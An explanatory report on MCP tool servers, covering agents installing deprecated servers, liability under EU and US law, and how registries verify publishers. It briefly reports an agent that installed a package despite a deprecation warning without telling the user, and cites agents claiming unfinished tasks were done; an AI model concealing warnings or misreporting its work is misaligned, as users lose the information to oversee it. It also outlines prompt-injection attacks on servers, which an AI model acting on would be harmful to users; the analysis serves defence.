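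The researchers examined transcripts of real sessions in which an AI coding agent had installed or suggested a deprecated MCP server, one that its publisher advises people to stop using. In 98% of these sessions, the agent appeared to have supplied the server's name from its model's training data. The user had asked for the old package by name in only 2%. The study does not measure how often agents install deprecated servers, because it looked only at sessions that involved one.

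A developer might ask an agent to "set up a GitHub MCP", for example. GitHub maintains its own server, but in the session Glow Labs documents, the agent chose an old reference server from Anthropic instead. That server's code page has a notice that it will receive no more security updates. Glow Labs saw the same pattern in five products, including Claude Code, Cursor and Codex CLI, and with models from Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI.

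Glow Labs found four high-severity flaws in the old reference servers. The worst is in a server that lets an agent control a web browser. Planted text can make the agent start any program on the computer in place of the browser. The developer's earlier approval of web browsing also covers starting that program. Glow Labs has seen no attacks that use the flaws.

The deprecated packages have had more than 17.3 million downloads since July 2025, an average of about a million a month. Automated systems can download the same package repeatedly, so the number of affected computers must be much smaller. The total also includes downloads that didn't involve an agent.

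Companies may not know they have these servers. Software that monitors employees' computers detects a trusted program installing a public package, which looks routine. Tools that check a project's listed dependencies miss the server because it isn't listed. The flaws have no CVE entries, so searching the CVE database doesn't reveal them.

Nadav Claude Cohen, a vulnerability researcher at Glow, named four parties that could act. He gave most of the reasons below for why they have not, and only the package owners gave their own.

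*Makers of host applications* could refuse deprecated servers or warn about them, including those already installed. A maker that blocks these servers protects its own customers immediately, even if its competitors do nothing, so Cohen's objection that "it works only if every harness [host application] does it" is too pessimistic. Anderson and Moore found that some internet security protocols spread because each firm that adopted them benefited without waiting for the others.

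*Model makers* could update their models, since the old names come from training data. Cohen thinks this unlikely because changing a model's weights is very expensive. Newer information might not be enough either. In one session, the agent looked up the package, received a message that it was deprecated, installed it anyway and did not tell the user. Model makers would therefore also have to train models to act on such warnings, or at least pass them on.

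*The package owners* could fix the flaws, which Cohen calls the only remedy that protects people who keep using the servers. The maintainers closed Glow Labs' report as out of scope, saying they had archived the code in May 2025 and no longer maintained it. They said they would consider marking the npm package as deprecated, but npx still installs deprecated packages.

*Security companies* can use the hooks in many host applications to check an action before the agent carries it out. Cohen says this "works today" and doesn't require waiting for anyone else. But it protects only people who install a security company's product, and Glow is itself a security company.

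npm's rules prevent owners from removing the packages, which would be simpler. According to Help Net Security, an owner can withdraw a package only if nobody else co-owns it, no other public package depends on it, and its weekly downloads are below 300. The old GitHub server had 185,239 downloads in one week and has six owners. The rule protects programs that would break if a package they need disappeared, but it also makes an unsafe package harder to withdraw as more people use it. npm's operator removes malware, but Cohen found no case in which it had removed a package because of a vulnerability.

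If the volunteer abandoned the calendar server, the company could end up in the same position. The volunteer would have no reason to keep working on it, and a model trained on old web pages might go on recommending it for years. Glow Labs advises companies to approve one server for each service, preferably from the service's owner, after checking that it hasn't been deprecated. This is easier for a small company than reviewing code, as long as employees' agents can't install other servers by themselves.

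### What a user's approval covers

Anthropic and Cursor replied to OX that the user had a chance to refuse. This argument has some force. A company using the tools knows the value of its data better than anyone else, and it would have less reason to read what it approves if its approvals carried no responsibility. Calabresi and Melamed also favour leaving a decision to the party best placed to weigh its benefits against its costs, but that party has to know what the costs are.

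Users often do not choose the tools their agents install. The developer who asked for a GitHub server agreed to a purpose, and the agent chose the package. If a permission dialog then appears, the developer sees a plausible name and has no particular reason to suspect that a maintained alternative exists. In the session where the agent did not report the deprecation warning, even a careful user lacked the information needed to question the choice.

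Combinations of servers also weaken the argument. The company approved the calendar server and the email server separately, and never had to decide whether the two should work together. With ten servers, an administrator gives ten approvals, but no dialog covers any of the 45 possible pairs.

Asking the employee to approve a particular call can still work. If the chat app displays the full email and its recipient before sending, the employee may well notice that a month of appointments is about to go to an unknown address. This safeguard depends on the app's maker showing the whole message and on the employee not having switched on auto-run. Even then, the employee can consent only for the company. Clients whose names and meetings are in the email never had a chance to refuse, and may not know that the company uses an assistant.

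## What the law asks of tool publishers, agent makers and deployers

Suppose the company that uses the calendar server is in the European Union. The volunteer released the server free of charge under an open-source licence. A flaw in the server lets a stranger read a customer's name, phone number and appointments. Under EU law, the customer's best claim is against the company, which decided to run personal data through its assistant. The volunteer owes the customer almost nothing, and the maker of the chat app owes only slightly more.

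Four EU laws are relevant. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) protects personal data, and the AI Act sets rules for AI systems. The Product Liability Directive lets people claim compensation for harm from defective products. The Cyber Resilience Act sets security rules for software and connected devices. Each row of the table changes one fact in the case.

| What changes | GDPR | AI Act | Product Liability Directive | Cyber Resilience Act |
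|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | The company answers for the leak | Transparency duties only | No compensation for a leak alone | No duties for the volunteer |
| The volunteer sells the server | The company still answers | No change | The volunteer becomes liable for some kinds of damage, but not for a leak alone | The volunteer has a manufacturer's duties if users download the server |
| The company uses the assistant for high-risk work | The company still answers | Strict duties from December 2027, but no written agreement with an open-source publisher | Still nothing for a leak alone | No change |
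| The agent chose the server itself | The company still answers | No change unless the work is also high-risk | Still nothing for a leak alone, and unclear who pays for other damage | No change |

### The company's duties under the GDPR

The GDPR puts the main responsibility on the controller, the party that decides why and how to process personal data. *AI Agents Under EU Law* (Nannini, Smith and colleagues, 2026) summarises guidance on agents that Spain's data protection authority issued in February 2026. In the authority's view, a controller that deploys an agent remains responsible even when the agent acts autonomously. The Dutch authority took a similar position that month. Under this approach, a company is still responsible if its assistant picked the server.

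After a leak like this one, the company normally has 72 hours to notify the data protection authority. The customer can claim compensation under the GDPR, including for distress.

The Spanish authority also adopted a version of Meta's "Rule of Two", under which an agent may have all three of the rule's abilities only with human oversight. An assistant with both a calendar server and an email server could easily have all three. If the company had switched on auto-run, that could count against it.

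The volunteer's legal position depends on where the server runs. If it runs on the company's computers, the volunteer never receives the customer's data. If the volunteer hosts it and handles the data on the company's behalf, the GDPR requires a contract between the two. A company that sends its customers' appointments to a volunteer's server without such a contract has probably broken the law, even if no data leaks.

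### The AI Act's written agreement

The AI Act places most duties on the provider, who develops an AI system and offers it under its own name. Here the maker of the chat app is the provider and the company is the deployer. The Act has no separate category for agents. The European Commission's *How are AI agents addressed within the AI Act?* explains that the existing rules for AI systems and models cover them, but calls the Commission's thinking on agents "only preliminary". An assistant that only manages appointments mainly faces transparency rules, which have applied since 2 August 2026. For example, people who interact with it must be able to learn that it is an AI.

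Much stricter duties apply to high-risk systems. These include AI used in certain regulated products and AI intended for sensitive areas such as employment and education. A calendar assistant could become high-risk if the company used it to rank job applicants and book interviews accordingly. The duties for sensitive areas start on 2 December 2027, and those for regulated products on 2 August 2028. The Digital Omnibus, a set of amendments the EU adopted in June 2026, set both dates. The original Act would have required employment systems to comply from August 2026.

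The company could also become the provider. According to the European Commission's *Article 25*, this happens when a deployer changes a system's intended purpose in a way that makes it high-risk. The original provider must then supply documentation, explain known limitations and give access for testing, unless it clearly specified that its system was not to be changed into a high-risk one.

Gardhouse and colleagues report that draft Commission guidelines from May 2026 make this defence harder for general-purpose assistants. A maker would have to exclude high-risk uses consistently in its instructions, contracts and terms of service. A disclaimer alone would not be enough if the other materials showed that such uses were feasible and foreseeable.

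Article 25(4) requires the provider of a high-risk system and the supplier of a tool used in it to sign a written agreement. The agreement must specify the information, technical access and other help that the provider needs to comply with the Act. The Commission's AI Office may publish model terms, which would be voluntary.

The requirement does not apply to publishers, including volunteers, who offer tools to the public under a free and open-source licence. The provider is still responsible for the finished system but gets less help with it. The exemption could cover much of the official registry, where most servers point to a public repository, although public code does not always carry an open-source licence.

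#### Does an agent's choice of tools defeat the rule?

Nannini and colleagues argue that Article 25(4) presupposes a contract that often cannot exist. An agent may find a server in a registry and connect to it months after the provider assessed the system. The provider had no reason to contact that server's publisher, and may not know the publisher exists. Tool publishers also fall almost entirely outside the Act's categories, because they supply neither a general-purpose model nor an AI system.

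After release, providers must also monitor how their high-risk systems perform, including how they interact with other AI systems. But the Act only encourages tool publishers to cooperate and gives providers no way to make them do so. A provider's assessment may therefore describe a set of tools that the agent no longer uses.

In *The EU AI Act bends for agentic AI. It need not break*, Donnelly traces the argument to a 2025 article by Jones and adds a dilemma about new tools. A system needs a new assessment after a substantial modification, which is a change that the provider did not plan for and that affects compliance or the system's purpose. If every new tool counted as one, the assessments would never end, but if none did, an agent could become much more dangerous without being reassessed.

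Article 25(4) covers tools that are "used or integrated" in a high-risk system, which seems to include tools the agent picks for itself. A provider can't sign agreements with unknown publishers, but it has arguably broken the rule if its agent connects to a closed-source server without an agreement. It can comply by limiting the agent to a list of open-source servers and servers whose publishers have signed an agreement. On this reading, the rule restricts the agent's choice of tools, which is reasonable for software that ranks job applicants.

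The provider's other duties do not depend on a contract. It must manage risks throughout the system's life, keep logs, make human oversight possible and protect the system from attack. Nannini and colleagues interpret the security duty strictly. If the assistant only needs to read a calendar, its connection should not allow it to change or delete events, because the model may do so even when instructed not to.

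Nannini and colleagues also treat choosing tools from a documented and tested catalogue as normal behaviour, not a substantial modification. This resolves Donnelly's dilemma for agents with a fixed list of tools. They conclude that a high-risk agent whose behaviour drifts in ways nobody can trace cannot currently meet the Act's requirements.

Their criticism is strongest on publishers. A provider can refuse an open-source server, but it can't require the publisher to explain the code, report flaws or announce changes. Testing the server itself has limits, because an agent that can choose among *k* tools at each of *n* steps has *k*^*n* possible sequences. Ten tools and five steps give 100,000. Donnelly, whose company sells AI governance software, thinks only new legislation could bring tool publishers within the Act. Any such law would have to deal with volunteers who don't know that someone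 is using their server to rank job applicants.

The Act also gives the customer no compensation. The Commission had proposed a separate AI Liability Directive to help people claim damages, but formally withdrew it in October 2025.

### Compensation for defective software

The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2024), usually called the Product Liability Directive, makes manufacturers liable for defective products even if they were not careless. It covers products placed on the market or put into service from 9 December 2026. The *Corrigendum to Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2026) set this start date by changing "after 9 December" to "after 8 December". Older products remain under the 1985 directive, although a large enough software update can bring one under the new rules.

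Under the European Union directive, software counts as a product whether it runs on the user's computer or as an online service. The directive excludes free and open-source software developed or supplied outside a commercial activity. Its recitals, the explanatory notes at the start, add that uploading code to an open repository is not commercial in itself. Supplying the software becomes commercial if the publisher charges for it or collects personal data for purposes beyond improving its security or compatibility. Giving software away is not enough to qualify for the exclusion, because a company may do so to support its business.

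If the volunteer started selling the calendar server, the exclusion would no longer apply. The volunteer would be liable to an injured person as a manufacturer, and no clause in the licence could remove that liability.

#### Which damage counts

Even then, the customer would get nothing for the leak alone. The directive compensates people, not companies, and only for certain kinds of damage:

- death or personal injury, including medically recognised psychological harm
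- damage to property, unless the owner uses it only for work
- destruction or corruption of data that the owner does not use for work

According to the recitals, destroying data is different from leaking it, and a privacy infringement or a purely financial loss should not trigger liability by itself. If the flaw deleted an employee's family photos from a laptop, the employee could claim the cost of recovering them, though there might be no loss to compensate if a free backup existed. The directive would not cover the deletion of the company's customer records. A leak could still lead to a claim if it caused a medically recognised illness.

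Most of the attacks described earlier steal emails, passwords or business data, so the directive gives their victims little help. Its liability rules matter mainly when a tool destroys private files or contributes to an injury.

#### Who pays for a faulty component

A manufacturer is liable for defective components within its control, including those it builds in itself and those a third party adds with its consent. Under the recitals, a manufacturer consents by presenting a component as part of its product, but not merely by making a connection technically possible or recommending certain brands. For example, a company that advertises a smart television as including a video app is liable for defects in that app, even if buyers have to download it from someone else's website.

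The maker of a chat app that only supports MCP is therefore probably not liable for the volunteer's server. If it advertised the app as having calendar functions and sent users to that server for them, it probably would be liable for the free server's defects, even though the volunteer would not be. A catalogue inside the app falls in between, because a listing can look like either a recommendation or part of the product.

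If the agent chose the server, the maker never approved that particular component, but an injured person could argue that the maker consented in advance by building an agent that installs tools. A better argument may be that the chat app itself was defective. When courts assess a product's safety, they must consider the foreseeable effects of other products and the product's ability to acquire new features. According to the recitals, a manufacturer also remains liable if it designs a product that can develop unexpected behaviour. An app that installs unknown servers without checking them could therefore be defective, whoever controlled the server.

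If several manufacturers are liable, the injured person can claim the full amount from any of them. The one that pays can seek contributions from the others, but a larger customer can agree by contract to give up this right against a small software firm. An attacker's involvement does not reduce a manufacturer's liability. A commercial publisher can also be liable if it fails to supply necessary security updates while it still can, so it may remain liable after abandoning a server.

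#### When a registry might be liable

An online platform that is just an intermediary is liable only if it lets consumers buy from traders, makes the product look like its own or like something sold under its control, and fails to name a responsible business within a month of a request.

This rule doesn't seem to cover the official MCP Registry, which lists servers without selling them. It could cover a shop that sells servers inside a chat app, especially if customers saw only the app's brand. The shop's operator could usually avoid liability by naming the seller or another responsible business in the EU, so it has a financial reason to know who its publishers are.

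### The Cyber Resilience Act

The Cyber Resilience Act applies to commercial software that connects to a device or network. Mayoral-Vilches (2026), in *Certifying Ghosts*, explains that it requires manufacturers to follow a process but doesn't require their software to be free of flaws. They must assess risks, check third-party components, list the components they use, and fix vulnerabilities throughout a stated support period. Most of these duties apply from 11 December 2027.

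Reporting duties have applied since 11 September 2026. A manufacturer has 24 hours to report that someone is actively exploiting a vulnerability, and must send further reports later. Manufacturers generally do not have to report a newly discovered flaw if there is no evidence of an attack. Even a commercial publisher would not have to report the flaw in the calendar server if a researcher found it before any stranger exploited it.

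The volunteer has no manufacturer's duties while the server is free and non-commercial. A chat app maker that built the server into its product would still have to check the server. The volunteer would become a manufacturer by selling the server as a download.

Selling access to a hosted version might not have the same effect. Nannini and colleagues point out that a purely web-based service may fall outside the Act unless it is part of software or hardware that the publisher sells. The Act may therefore cover a server whose files the company can inspect but not a hosted server whose code it can't see.

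The Act has lighter rules for open-source stewards, which are organisations that give sustained support to open-source software intended for commercial use but are not its manufacturers. Article 24 requires stewards to have a documented security policy, cooperate with authorities, and report exploited vulnerabilities in software they help to develop. These duties apply from 11 December 2027, and a steward that breaches them faces no fine. The foundation behind MCP's official software kits might qualify as a steward, but the volunteer would not, because a steward must be a legal entity rather than an individual.

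Mayoral-Vilches argues that AI has already undermined the Act, because a product can pass its assessment and, without changing, become easy to attack soon afterwards. He cites data in which the median time from a flaw's disclosure to its exploitation fell from 771 days in 2018 to zero in 2025. His company develops the kind of AI security agents he recommends as a remedy. His criticism applies best to the assessment at release, since the duty to fix flaws continues after it. But if the calendar server is sold, the volunteer may have to issue a fix within hours, which is hard for one person.

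The Act does not compensate victims either, but a breach of it may help their case in court. Under the Product Liability Directive, a court must presume a product is defective if it breaches a mandatory safety requirement meant to prevent the damage in question. The manufacturer can then try to prove otherwise.

### United States law and tools assembled at runtime

The United States has no general federal law on liability for AI agents. If the company and its customer were in California, their dispute would depend mainly on state law and court-made rules.

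California's AB 316, which took effect on 1 January 2026, stops a defendant who "developed, modified, or used" an AI system from arguing that the AI caused the harm autonomously. The company therefore can't use that defence, but it can still argue that the volunteer's server caused the leak, because the law preserves other defences, including those about causation and other people's fault. The law does not create a new right to compensation or set out how several companies should share a loss.

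Under the component parts doctrine, as stated in the American Law Institute's *Restatement* of product liability law, the seller of a component is liable if the component itself was defective, or if the seller took a substantial part in integrating it into a product and the integration made the product defective. The doctrine concerns commercial sellers, so it wouldn't normally apply to a volunteer who gives software away.

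If someone sold the flawed calendar server, the seller would be responsible under the doctrine. The doctrine is less helpful for the calendar-invitation attack, in which neither server is defective and neither publisher helped combine them. Whoever assembled the product would then be responsible, and that could be the company, because its administrator installed both servers.

When the agent chooses the components, no person has assembled the product in the usual sense. In a June 2026 post for the *Berkeley Technology Law Journal*, Srinivasan argues that the doctrine assumes fixed components chosen in advance. Her main example is an agent that passes work to other companies' agents. A court would have to decide whether the first agent's developer is the assembler, even though the developer never specified the components. She sees a similar problem with the rule that an employer is liable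 for an employee's acts, because that rule requires someone to have authorised the acts.

Runtime assembly strains the doctrine, but courts can still examine the developer's decisions about how the agent searches for tools, what it checks and when it asks for approval. In a case like the one Glow Labs documented, an injured person could argue that a careful developer would have made the agent stop at the deprecation warning or report it. They could make this argument without first establishing who assembled the product.

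Such a claim would probably depend on negligence, a failure to take reasonable care. In the August 2026 Axios article *Making companies liable could rein in runaway AI*, law professor Ryan Calo says that US courts that see AI as socially useful are unlikely to hold its makers liable without fault. People who sue would have to show carelessness in testing, release, monitoring or safeguards, which is difficult while norms of reasonable practice are still forming.

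### Three ways to divide a loss

Srinivasan proposes that lawmakers decide how to divide liability when agents from several developers combine without a person's direct approval. She lists three options: joint and several liability, proportional fault, and a presumption that the developer of the coordinating agent is primarily responsible. All three could also apply to tools.

Suppose the leak costs the customer $100,000. A court with full evidence would put 40% of the fault on the maker of the chat app, 40% on the company and 20% on the volunteer, who has no money. In the table, the customer sues the app's maker first under joint liability, and the maker can't rebut the presumption.

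| Rule | Customer receives | App's maker pays in the end | Company pays in the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Joint and several liability | $100,000 | $60,000 | $40,000 |
| Proportional fault | $80,000 | $40,000 | $40,000 |
| Presumption against the agent's developer | $100,000 | $100,000 | $0 |

Under joint and several liability, the customer can collect the full damages from any one liable party, which can then seek contributions from the others. The objection is that a solvent business pays for a stranger's fault, as the app's maker does here by covering the volunteer's $20,000. The Product Liability Directive applies this rule only among parties liable under the Directive, so it does not make a non-commercial volunteer share the cost.

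Proportional fault makes each party pay only for its own share. This is fairer to the two companies, but the customer, who had no say in the choice of server, has to absorb the missing $20,000. A court also has little basis for dividing the fault without a record of what each tool did.

The presumption lets the customer sue without first working out what in the system failed. But it may punish the wrong party, since the app's maker may lack the records to show that an administrator ignored a warning. To protect itself, the maker might start collecting far more data about its customers' work. The rule also needs to define who counts as the agent's developer, because a company may build its own agent from an open model and someone else's framework.

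Srinivasan presents the three as alternatives, but they could work together. The presumption determines who has to prove what, while the other two determine who bears the loss if someone can't pay. A presumption makes most sense when the agent chose the server, since the agent's developer designed the selection process. If the company's administrator chose the server, there is less reason to apply the presumption to the developer.

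### Logs as evidence

Srinivasan considers missing records the central problem and would require a log whenever one agent hands work to another. The log would record which agent acted, who developed it, what instructions it received and what it produced. In the calendar case, the important events are tool calls, so a logging law would have to cover those too.

AAIF's *The EU AI Act and the new rules for building AI agents* recommends recording what the agent requested, what happened, and which model and policy versions were active. For outside tools, the log should also include the server's version and the description the model read, because the publisher could change that description before anyone investigates.

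From December 2027, the AI Act will require high-risk systems to keep logs automatically, but this requirement won't cover ordinary calendar assistants. The Product Liability Directive gives companies other reasons to keep records. If a claim is plausible, a court can order the defendant to disclose relevant evidence, and must presume the product is defective if the defendant fails to do so. The court must also presume a defect if the product lacks logging functions that the law requires.

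The directive also helps claimants who face excessive technical difficulty by requiring them to show only that a defect, or its link to the damage, is likely. The manufacturer can contest each of these presumptions. Srinivasan expects that in the United States, by contrast, missing records would mostly hurt the person who sues.

The law professor Anat Lior told Axios that if a self-driving car runs a red light, a court may infer fault without examining the car's data. When appointments are leaked, it is seldom as easy to identify a single cause.

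The host application has to record an agent's actual calls and results, because the agent's own account is not reliable. Nannini and colleagues cite a study in which agents reported finishing tasks when the state of the system showed otherwise. But a full record contains another copy of the customer's appointments, which can also leak, and the GDPR requires companies to keep no more personal data than they need. A logging law would therefore also have to limit what the logs contain, who can access them and how long they are kept.

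### Voluntary frameworks and the lack of court decisions

The US and Singapore have begun work on agents without imposing new duties. The US standards agency, NIST, announced its AI Agent Standards Initiative in February 2026. According to Srinivasan, one of the initiative's priorities is establishing an agent's identity, and a related paper explores how existing identity standards could apply. NIST has also asked for comments on prompt injection and other threats to agents. Singapore published its Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI in January 2026, the first government framework specifically for agents.

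Both frameworks could help define reasonable care, though neither determines who pays for a leak. If recognised guidance recommended checking an outside server before installation, a company that skipped the check would find it harder to argue that it had acted carefully. Companies could also write such recommendations into their contracts with makers of host applications, but a volunteer who signs no contract would be largely unaffected.

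No court appears to have decided a case in which a third-party tool caused harm through someone's AI agent. Axios described a dozen lawsuits against OpenAI over alleged harm from ChatGPT, and others against health insurers over AI-assisted refusals of care, but mentioned no judgment about an outside tool. EU courts cannot yet have applied the new rules, because the Product Liability Directive covers only products released from 9 December 2026 and the high-risk duties start a year later. The first rulings may therefore rest on older negligence, contract and data protection law.

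## How a registry can establish who published a tool

If the calendar server leaked a customer's appointments, the company would want to know who had published it. The official MCP Registry could provide the GitHub account name or web domain that it checked before listing the server. That might not identify a person, because the registry doesn't ask publishers for a legal name or an address.

### The official registry's check, step by step

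The publishing tutorial of the Model Context Protocol project begins at the package host, so the volunteer's first step takes place on npm.

1. The volunteer picks a name for the server, such as io.github.volunteer/calendar, writes it into a settings file inside the package and uploads the package. So far the name proves nothing, because anyone can write any name into a package of their own.

2. The volunteer logs in to the registry through GitHub. This rules out strangers who know the account's name but can't log in to it. It leaves open who the volunteer is, and a thief who has taken over the account passes just as easily.

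3. The registry gives the volunteer the matching namespace, which is the right to publish under names that begin with io.github.volunteer/. Nobody else can replace the calendar listing or add servers beside it. But publishers can put what they like after the slash, so a stranger could list a server as io.github.stranger/google-calendar without having any connection to Google.

4. The volunteer submits the listing, and the registry compares its name with the one inside the npm package. The two must match, so a stranger can't list the volunteer's package as their own. The stranger can still copy the code into a new package and list that. The registry also doesn't check whether the package matches the code on GitHub.

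A publisher can log in to the registry with a web domain instead of a GitHub account. As the Model Context Protocol project's guide to authentication explains, the publisher creates a pair of cryptographic keys and keeps one private. The public key goes into a file on the website or into the domain's entry in DNS, the internet's address book. The publisher then signs the login with the private key, and the registry checks the signature against the public one. Whoever controls example.com can publish under names that begin with com.example/. The registry accepts any valid key published on the domain, so a company that changes its key must also delete the old public key. Otherwise, a former employee who kept the old private key could still publish in the company's name.

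The registry grants a GitHub organisation's shared namespace only to the organisation's owners. Ordinary members used to get it too, so any of them could overwrite the organisation's servers.

The fourth step varies with the type of package. According to Model Context Protocol's *Package Types*, Python packages include the server's name in their description, and container images include it in a label. MCPB bundles don't have to include it. Their web address only has to contain the letters "mcp", so a stranger could apparently list the volunteer's bundle under the stranger's own name. The listing must include a hash, a short fingerprint that changes whenever the file does. Host applications check the hash before they install the bundle, but the registry doesn't. A remote server has no package that could include its name, and Kraishan found 370 servers that had moved to a different host while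 keeping their names.

The check has had flaws. NVD's *CVE-2026-45781 Detail* (2026) describes one that let publishers list container images they did not control, because the registry accepted some listings without completing the comparison. Version 1.7.9 of the registry's software fixed it. GitLab's *CVE-2026-44428* (2026) describes another that could have let someone running a second copy of the registry publish under another person's GitHub namespace.

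PolicyLayer, a security vendor, points out that the npm account behind the fake Postmark server did not match Postmark. The registry's check would have kept the impostor from using a name based on Postmark's domain, but not from listing the server under a personal GitHub account with "postmark-mcp" after the slash. An administrator would have had to notice the difference. Model Context Protocol's *Terms of Service* forbids listings that falsely imply a link with someone else, and anyone can report an impostor to the registry's maintainers, who can remove the entry. But someone has to recognise the impostor first, which was difficult here because the fake server worked normally for 15 versions.

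### Agent Name Service

A newer system, Agent Name Service (ANS), also starts from web domains but keeps checking identity after registration. It began in 2025 as a draft standard and launched as a Linux Foundation project in November 2026, with eleven organisations involved, including GoDaddy, Cloudflare and Salesforce. The Linux news site It's FOSS describes how it works.

An operator first proves that it controls a domain, then gets certificates for its agent. A certificate is a signed statement that a particular cryptographic key belongs to a particular name. Each version of the agent has its own name, such as ans://v1.4.2.travel.example.com for version 1.4.2 of a travel agent. Every registration goes into a public log, so a company can check whether anyone has registered an agent under its domain without permission.

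With the Agent Name Service (ANS), when an AI travel agent contacts an airline's booking service, the service can check that the agent's registration exists, that nobody has revoked it, and that the agent holds the right key. An impostor that copies the agent's name fails the key check, and an agent whose operator has withdrawn it fails the revocation check. The booking service, rather than ANS, determines what the agent may do. The MCP Registry, by contrast, checks the publisher only at publication.

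ANS names agents rather than tools, so the company's assistant could have an ANS name while the calendar server it calls has none. Part of what tools would need already exists, because ANS publishes its DNS records in the format of DNS-AID, a sister project that the Linux Foundation (2026) describes as covering both agents and MCP servers. But several things would have to change before ANS could name tools.

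ANS helps a service decide whether to trust an agent that contacts it. With tools, the host application contacts the server, so the host would have to check the server first. Makers of host applications would need to build in this check and decide what happens when it fails.

Local servers would also need a different kind of proof. A remote calendar server could show that it holds a key, but if a copy on an employee's laptop held the key, the laptop's owner could read it. A local server's ANS name would instead have to include or point to the hash of an exact package. With a remote server, the volunteer could change the code and keep using the name for version 1.4.2. Recording a hash of the tool descriptions would reveal changes to the descriptions, but not to the code. Finally, every publisher would need a domain, and many volunteers have only a GitHub account.

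### What a "verified" mark can mean

Catalogues use words such as "verified" and "official" for at least three different claims, each of which needs its own evidence.

| Claim | Evidence | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| This account published the tool | A successful login | Who controls the account |
| This known organisation published the tool | A login, plus a check that the account or domain belongs to the organisation | Whether the organisation's code is safe |
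| This code came from that source | A signed build record | Whether the source is safe, and who wrote it |

The official registry establishes that a publisher controls the namespace a tool is published under. A namespace based on a domain name comes close to establishing which organisation published the tool, but only for readers who know which domain that organisation uses. Someone who registered hubspot-tools.com could publish under com.hubspot-tools/ without working for the software company HubSpot.

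Other catalogues try to establish the second claim themselves. UpGuard (2026), which sells protection against brand impersonation, compared four catalogues in April. GitHub's registry listed only 57 servers, all from established companies. Smithery, a marketplace with over 3,500 servers, gave its "official" badge to 8% of a sample of 847. The largest catalogue, mcp.so, also used "official" labels, but its criteria were vague. UpGuard found no "verified" field in the official registry. The calendar server could pass the official registry's check but could not get into GitHub's list, even though its code is the same in both cases.

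These marks can help an administrator avoid impostors but, given the weak link between badges and flaws, not bugs.

### Signed build records

A signed build record is the usual evidence for the third claim. Normally the volunteer would build the package on a laptop and upload it, and users would have to trust that it matched the code on GitHub. With a build record, an outside service fetches one exact version of the code from GitHub, builds the package and computes its hash. The service then signs a statement containing the hash, the repository's address and the code version.

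The company's software can hash the package it downloaded, compare the result with the hash in the record, and check the build service's signature. It must also check that the record names the expected repository, because an impostor can get a valid record for a package built from their own repository.

A thief who steals the volunteer's npm password can upload a version that copies appointments to another server, but can't produce a build record linking that version to the volunteer's repository. A host application that requires such a record would reject the update. If the thief has also taken over the GitHub account, the record will be valid, but the malicious code has to appear in the public repository, where somebody may notice it. A build record doesn't help if the volunteer hosts the server, because the company never receives a package to compare.

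npm has accepted such records since 2023. Kraishan nevertheless describes signatures and records of origin as largely absent from the MCP ecosystem. WorkOS, which sells login software, explains that the official registry leaves checks of signatures and hashes to subregistries and host applications. A maker of host applications that wanted to require build records today would therefore have to reject most servers, probably including the calendar server.

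### Lookalike names

Publishers of MCP servers often add "mcp" or "mcp-server" to the name of the product they connect to, and no rule determines which form is the real one. In mid-2025 Li and Gao searched npm for MCP packages whose names differed only in such additions. They found 408 groups, and in 80.6% of them the packages had different maintainers. A user who doesn't remember the exact name could easily install the wrong developer's package. Li and Gao did not report how many of these packages were impostors, and in many groups two developers may simply have written a server for the same product.

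UpGuard's newer count has the same limitation. It took 43 brand names from verified servers and searched four catalogues for unverified servers that used them. It found between 3 and 15 of these for every official server, and together they made up 10–16% of all the servers. UpGuard calls them lookalikes, but a developer who writes an honest HubSpot connector has good reason to put "HubSpot" in its name. The figure measures how many servers a user could mistake for official ones, not how many are fraudulent. The data may also be rather old, since UpGuard reports about 1,000 servers in the official registry, less than a third of Bharti's count for that month.

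UpGuard also found misspelled server names in a collection of 18,000 settings files for Claude Code, Anthropic's coding assistant. These misspellings don't show that people installed the wrong server, because the name in such a file is normally just a label that the user chooses and doesn't determine which program runs.

UpGuard found nine remote HubSpot servers on Smithery. All nine received traffic, but HubSpot provided only one of them. The most used server for GitHub ran code from an individual's account, so anyone who broke into that account could have reached thousands of developers.

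Individual tools can have the same name too. Li and Gao found 379 tools called "add". When two connected servers offered tools with the same name, Cursor called whichever came first in its list, even if the model had chosen the other. So even if an administrator had verified both publishers, Cursor could still send an email through the wrong server. The other three host applications Li and Gao tested did not make this mistake.

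An account name can also change owners. GitHub lets other people register a deleted account's name after 90 days, and a renamed account's former name is also available. Li and Gao found 212 dead catalogue links to deleted accounts whose names anyone could register, and 304 working links that used an account's former name, together about 1% of the links they checked. If the volunteer deleted the account "volunteer" and a stranger registered that name, the stranger could put a new calendar server at the old address. The stranger would apparently also pass the official registry's login check, which depends on who controls the name now.

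### Copied projects

A copied tool can have a name unlike the original's. In *Evaluating Tool Cloning in Agentic-AI Ecosystems* (2026), Kim, Jiang and colleagues compared the code of 7,508 MCP projects, excluding pairs by the same developer. They measured similarity in two ways and checked 20 pairs by hand at each level. In the most similar group, the checks confirmed 12 of 20 pairs as copies for one measure and 17 of 20 for the other.

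The 60% and 85% figures apply only to the most similar groups, which contained 758 and 517 pairs out of more than 29 million, and not to MCP servers as a whole. But many copies are probably outside those groups. By the first measure, 107,481 pairs had moderate similarity, and 5 of the 20 that the researchers checked were copies. Even the low end of the 95% interval, 11%, would mean more than 11,000 copied pairs.

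Copying is more common among skills. *Latent Reuse in Agent Skills* (Zhu, Guo and colleagues, 2026) found that 66.8% of 137,470 skills had at least one apparent copy. In 95.3% of the matching pairs, the two skills had different authors. The 66.8% figure may be too high. About 95% of the copies the matching program reported in a test were real, but half of the test pairs were copies. Almost all pairs in a real catalogue are unrelated, so false matches probably make up a larger share of the results there. Exact duplicates give a safer minimum of 20,016 entries, or 15%.

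Most of this copying may be legitimate, since open-source licences allow it. But a copy loses its history, which creates a problem for a registry. If the volunteer fixes a flaw in the calendar server, the fix doesn't reach a copy under another name, and the copy's users may not know that the original exists. A registry can't rely on the author's name in a file either. Zhu and colleagues describe a skill that someone restructured and republished with the original author's name still in it.

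Registries don't track copies of skills, but they could. Zhu and colleagues followed matches from 938 skills that contained security-relevant code to 6,376 related skills, 2,676 of which also contained such code. A registry that removed a malicious skill could search for related skills in the same way, without knowing who had published them.

### The debate over publisher identity

Some researchers want registries to require more than an account. *Towards Secure Agent Skills* argues that marketplaces must tie names to verified publishers to prevent large-scale impersonation. A registry could go further and ask every publisher for an identity document or a company registration. Supporters can argue that this could keep out people who have already caused harm and help victims find someone to hold liable.

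#### Blocking repeat offenders

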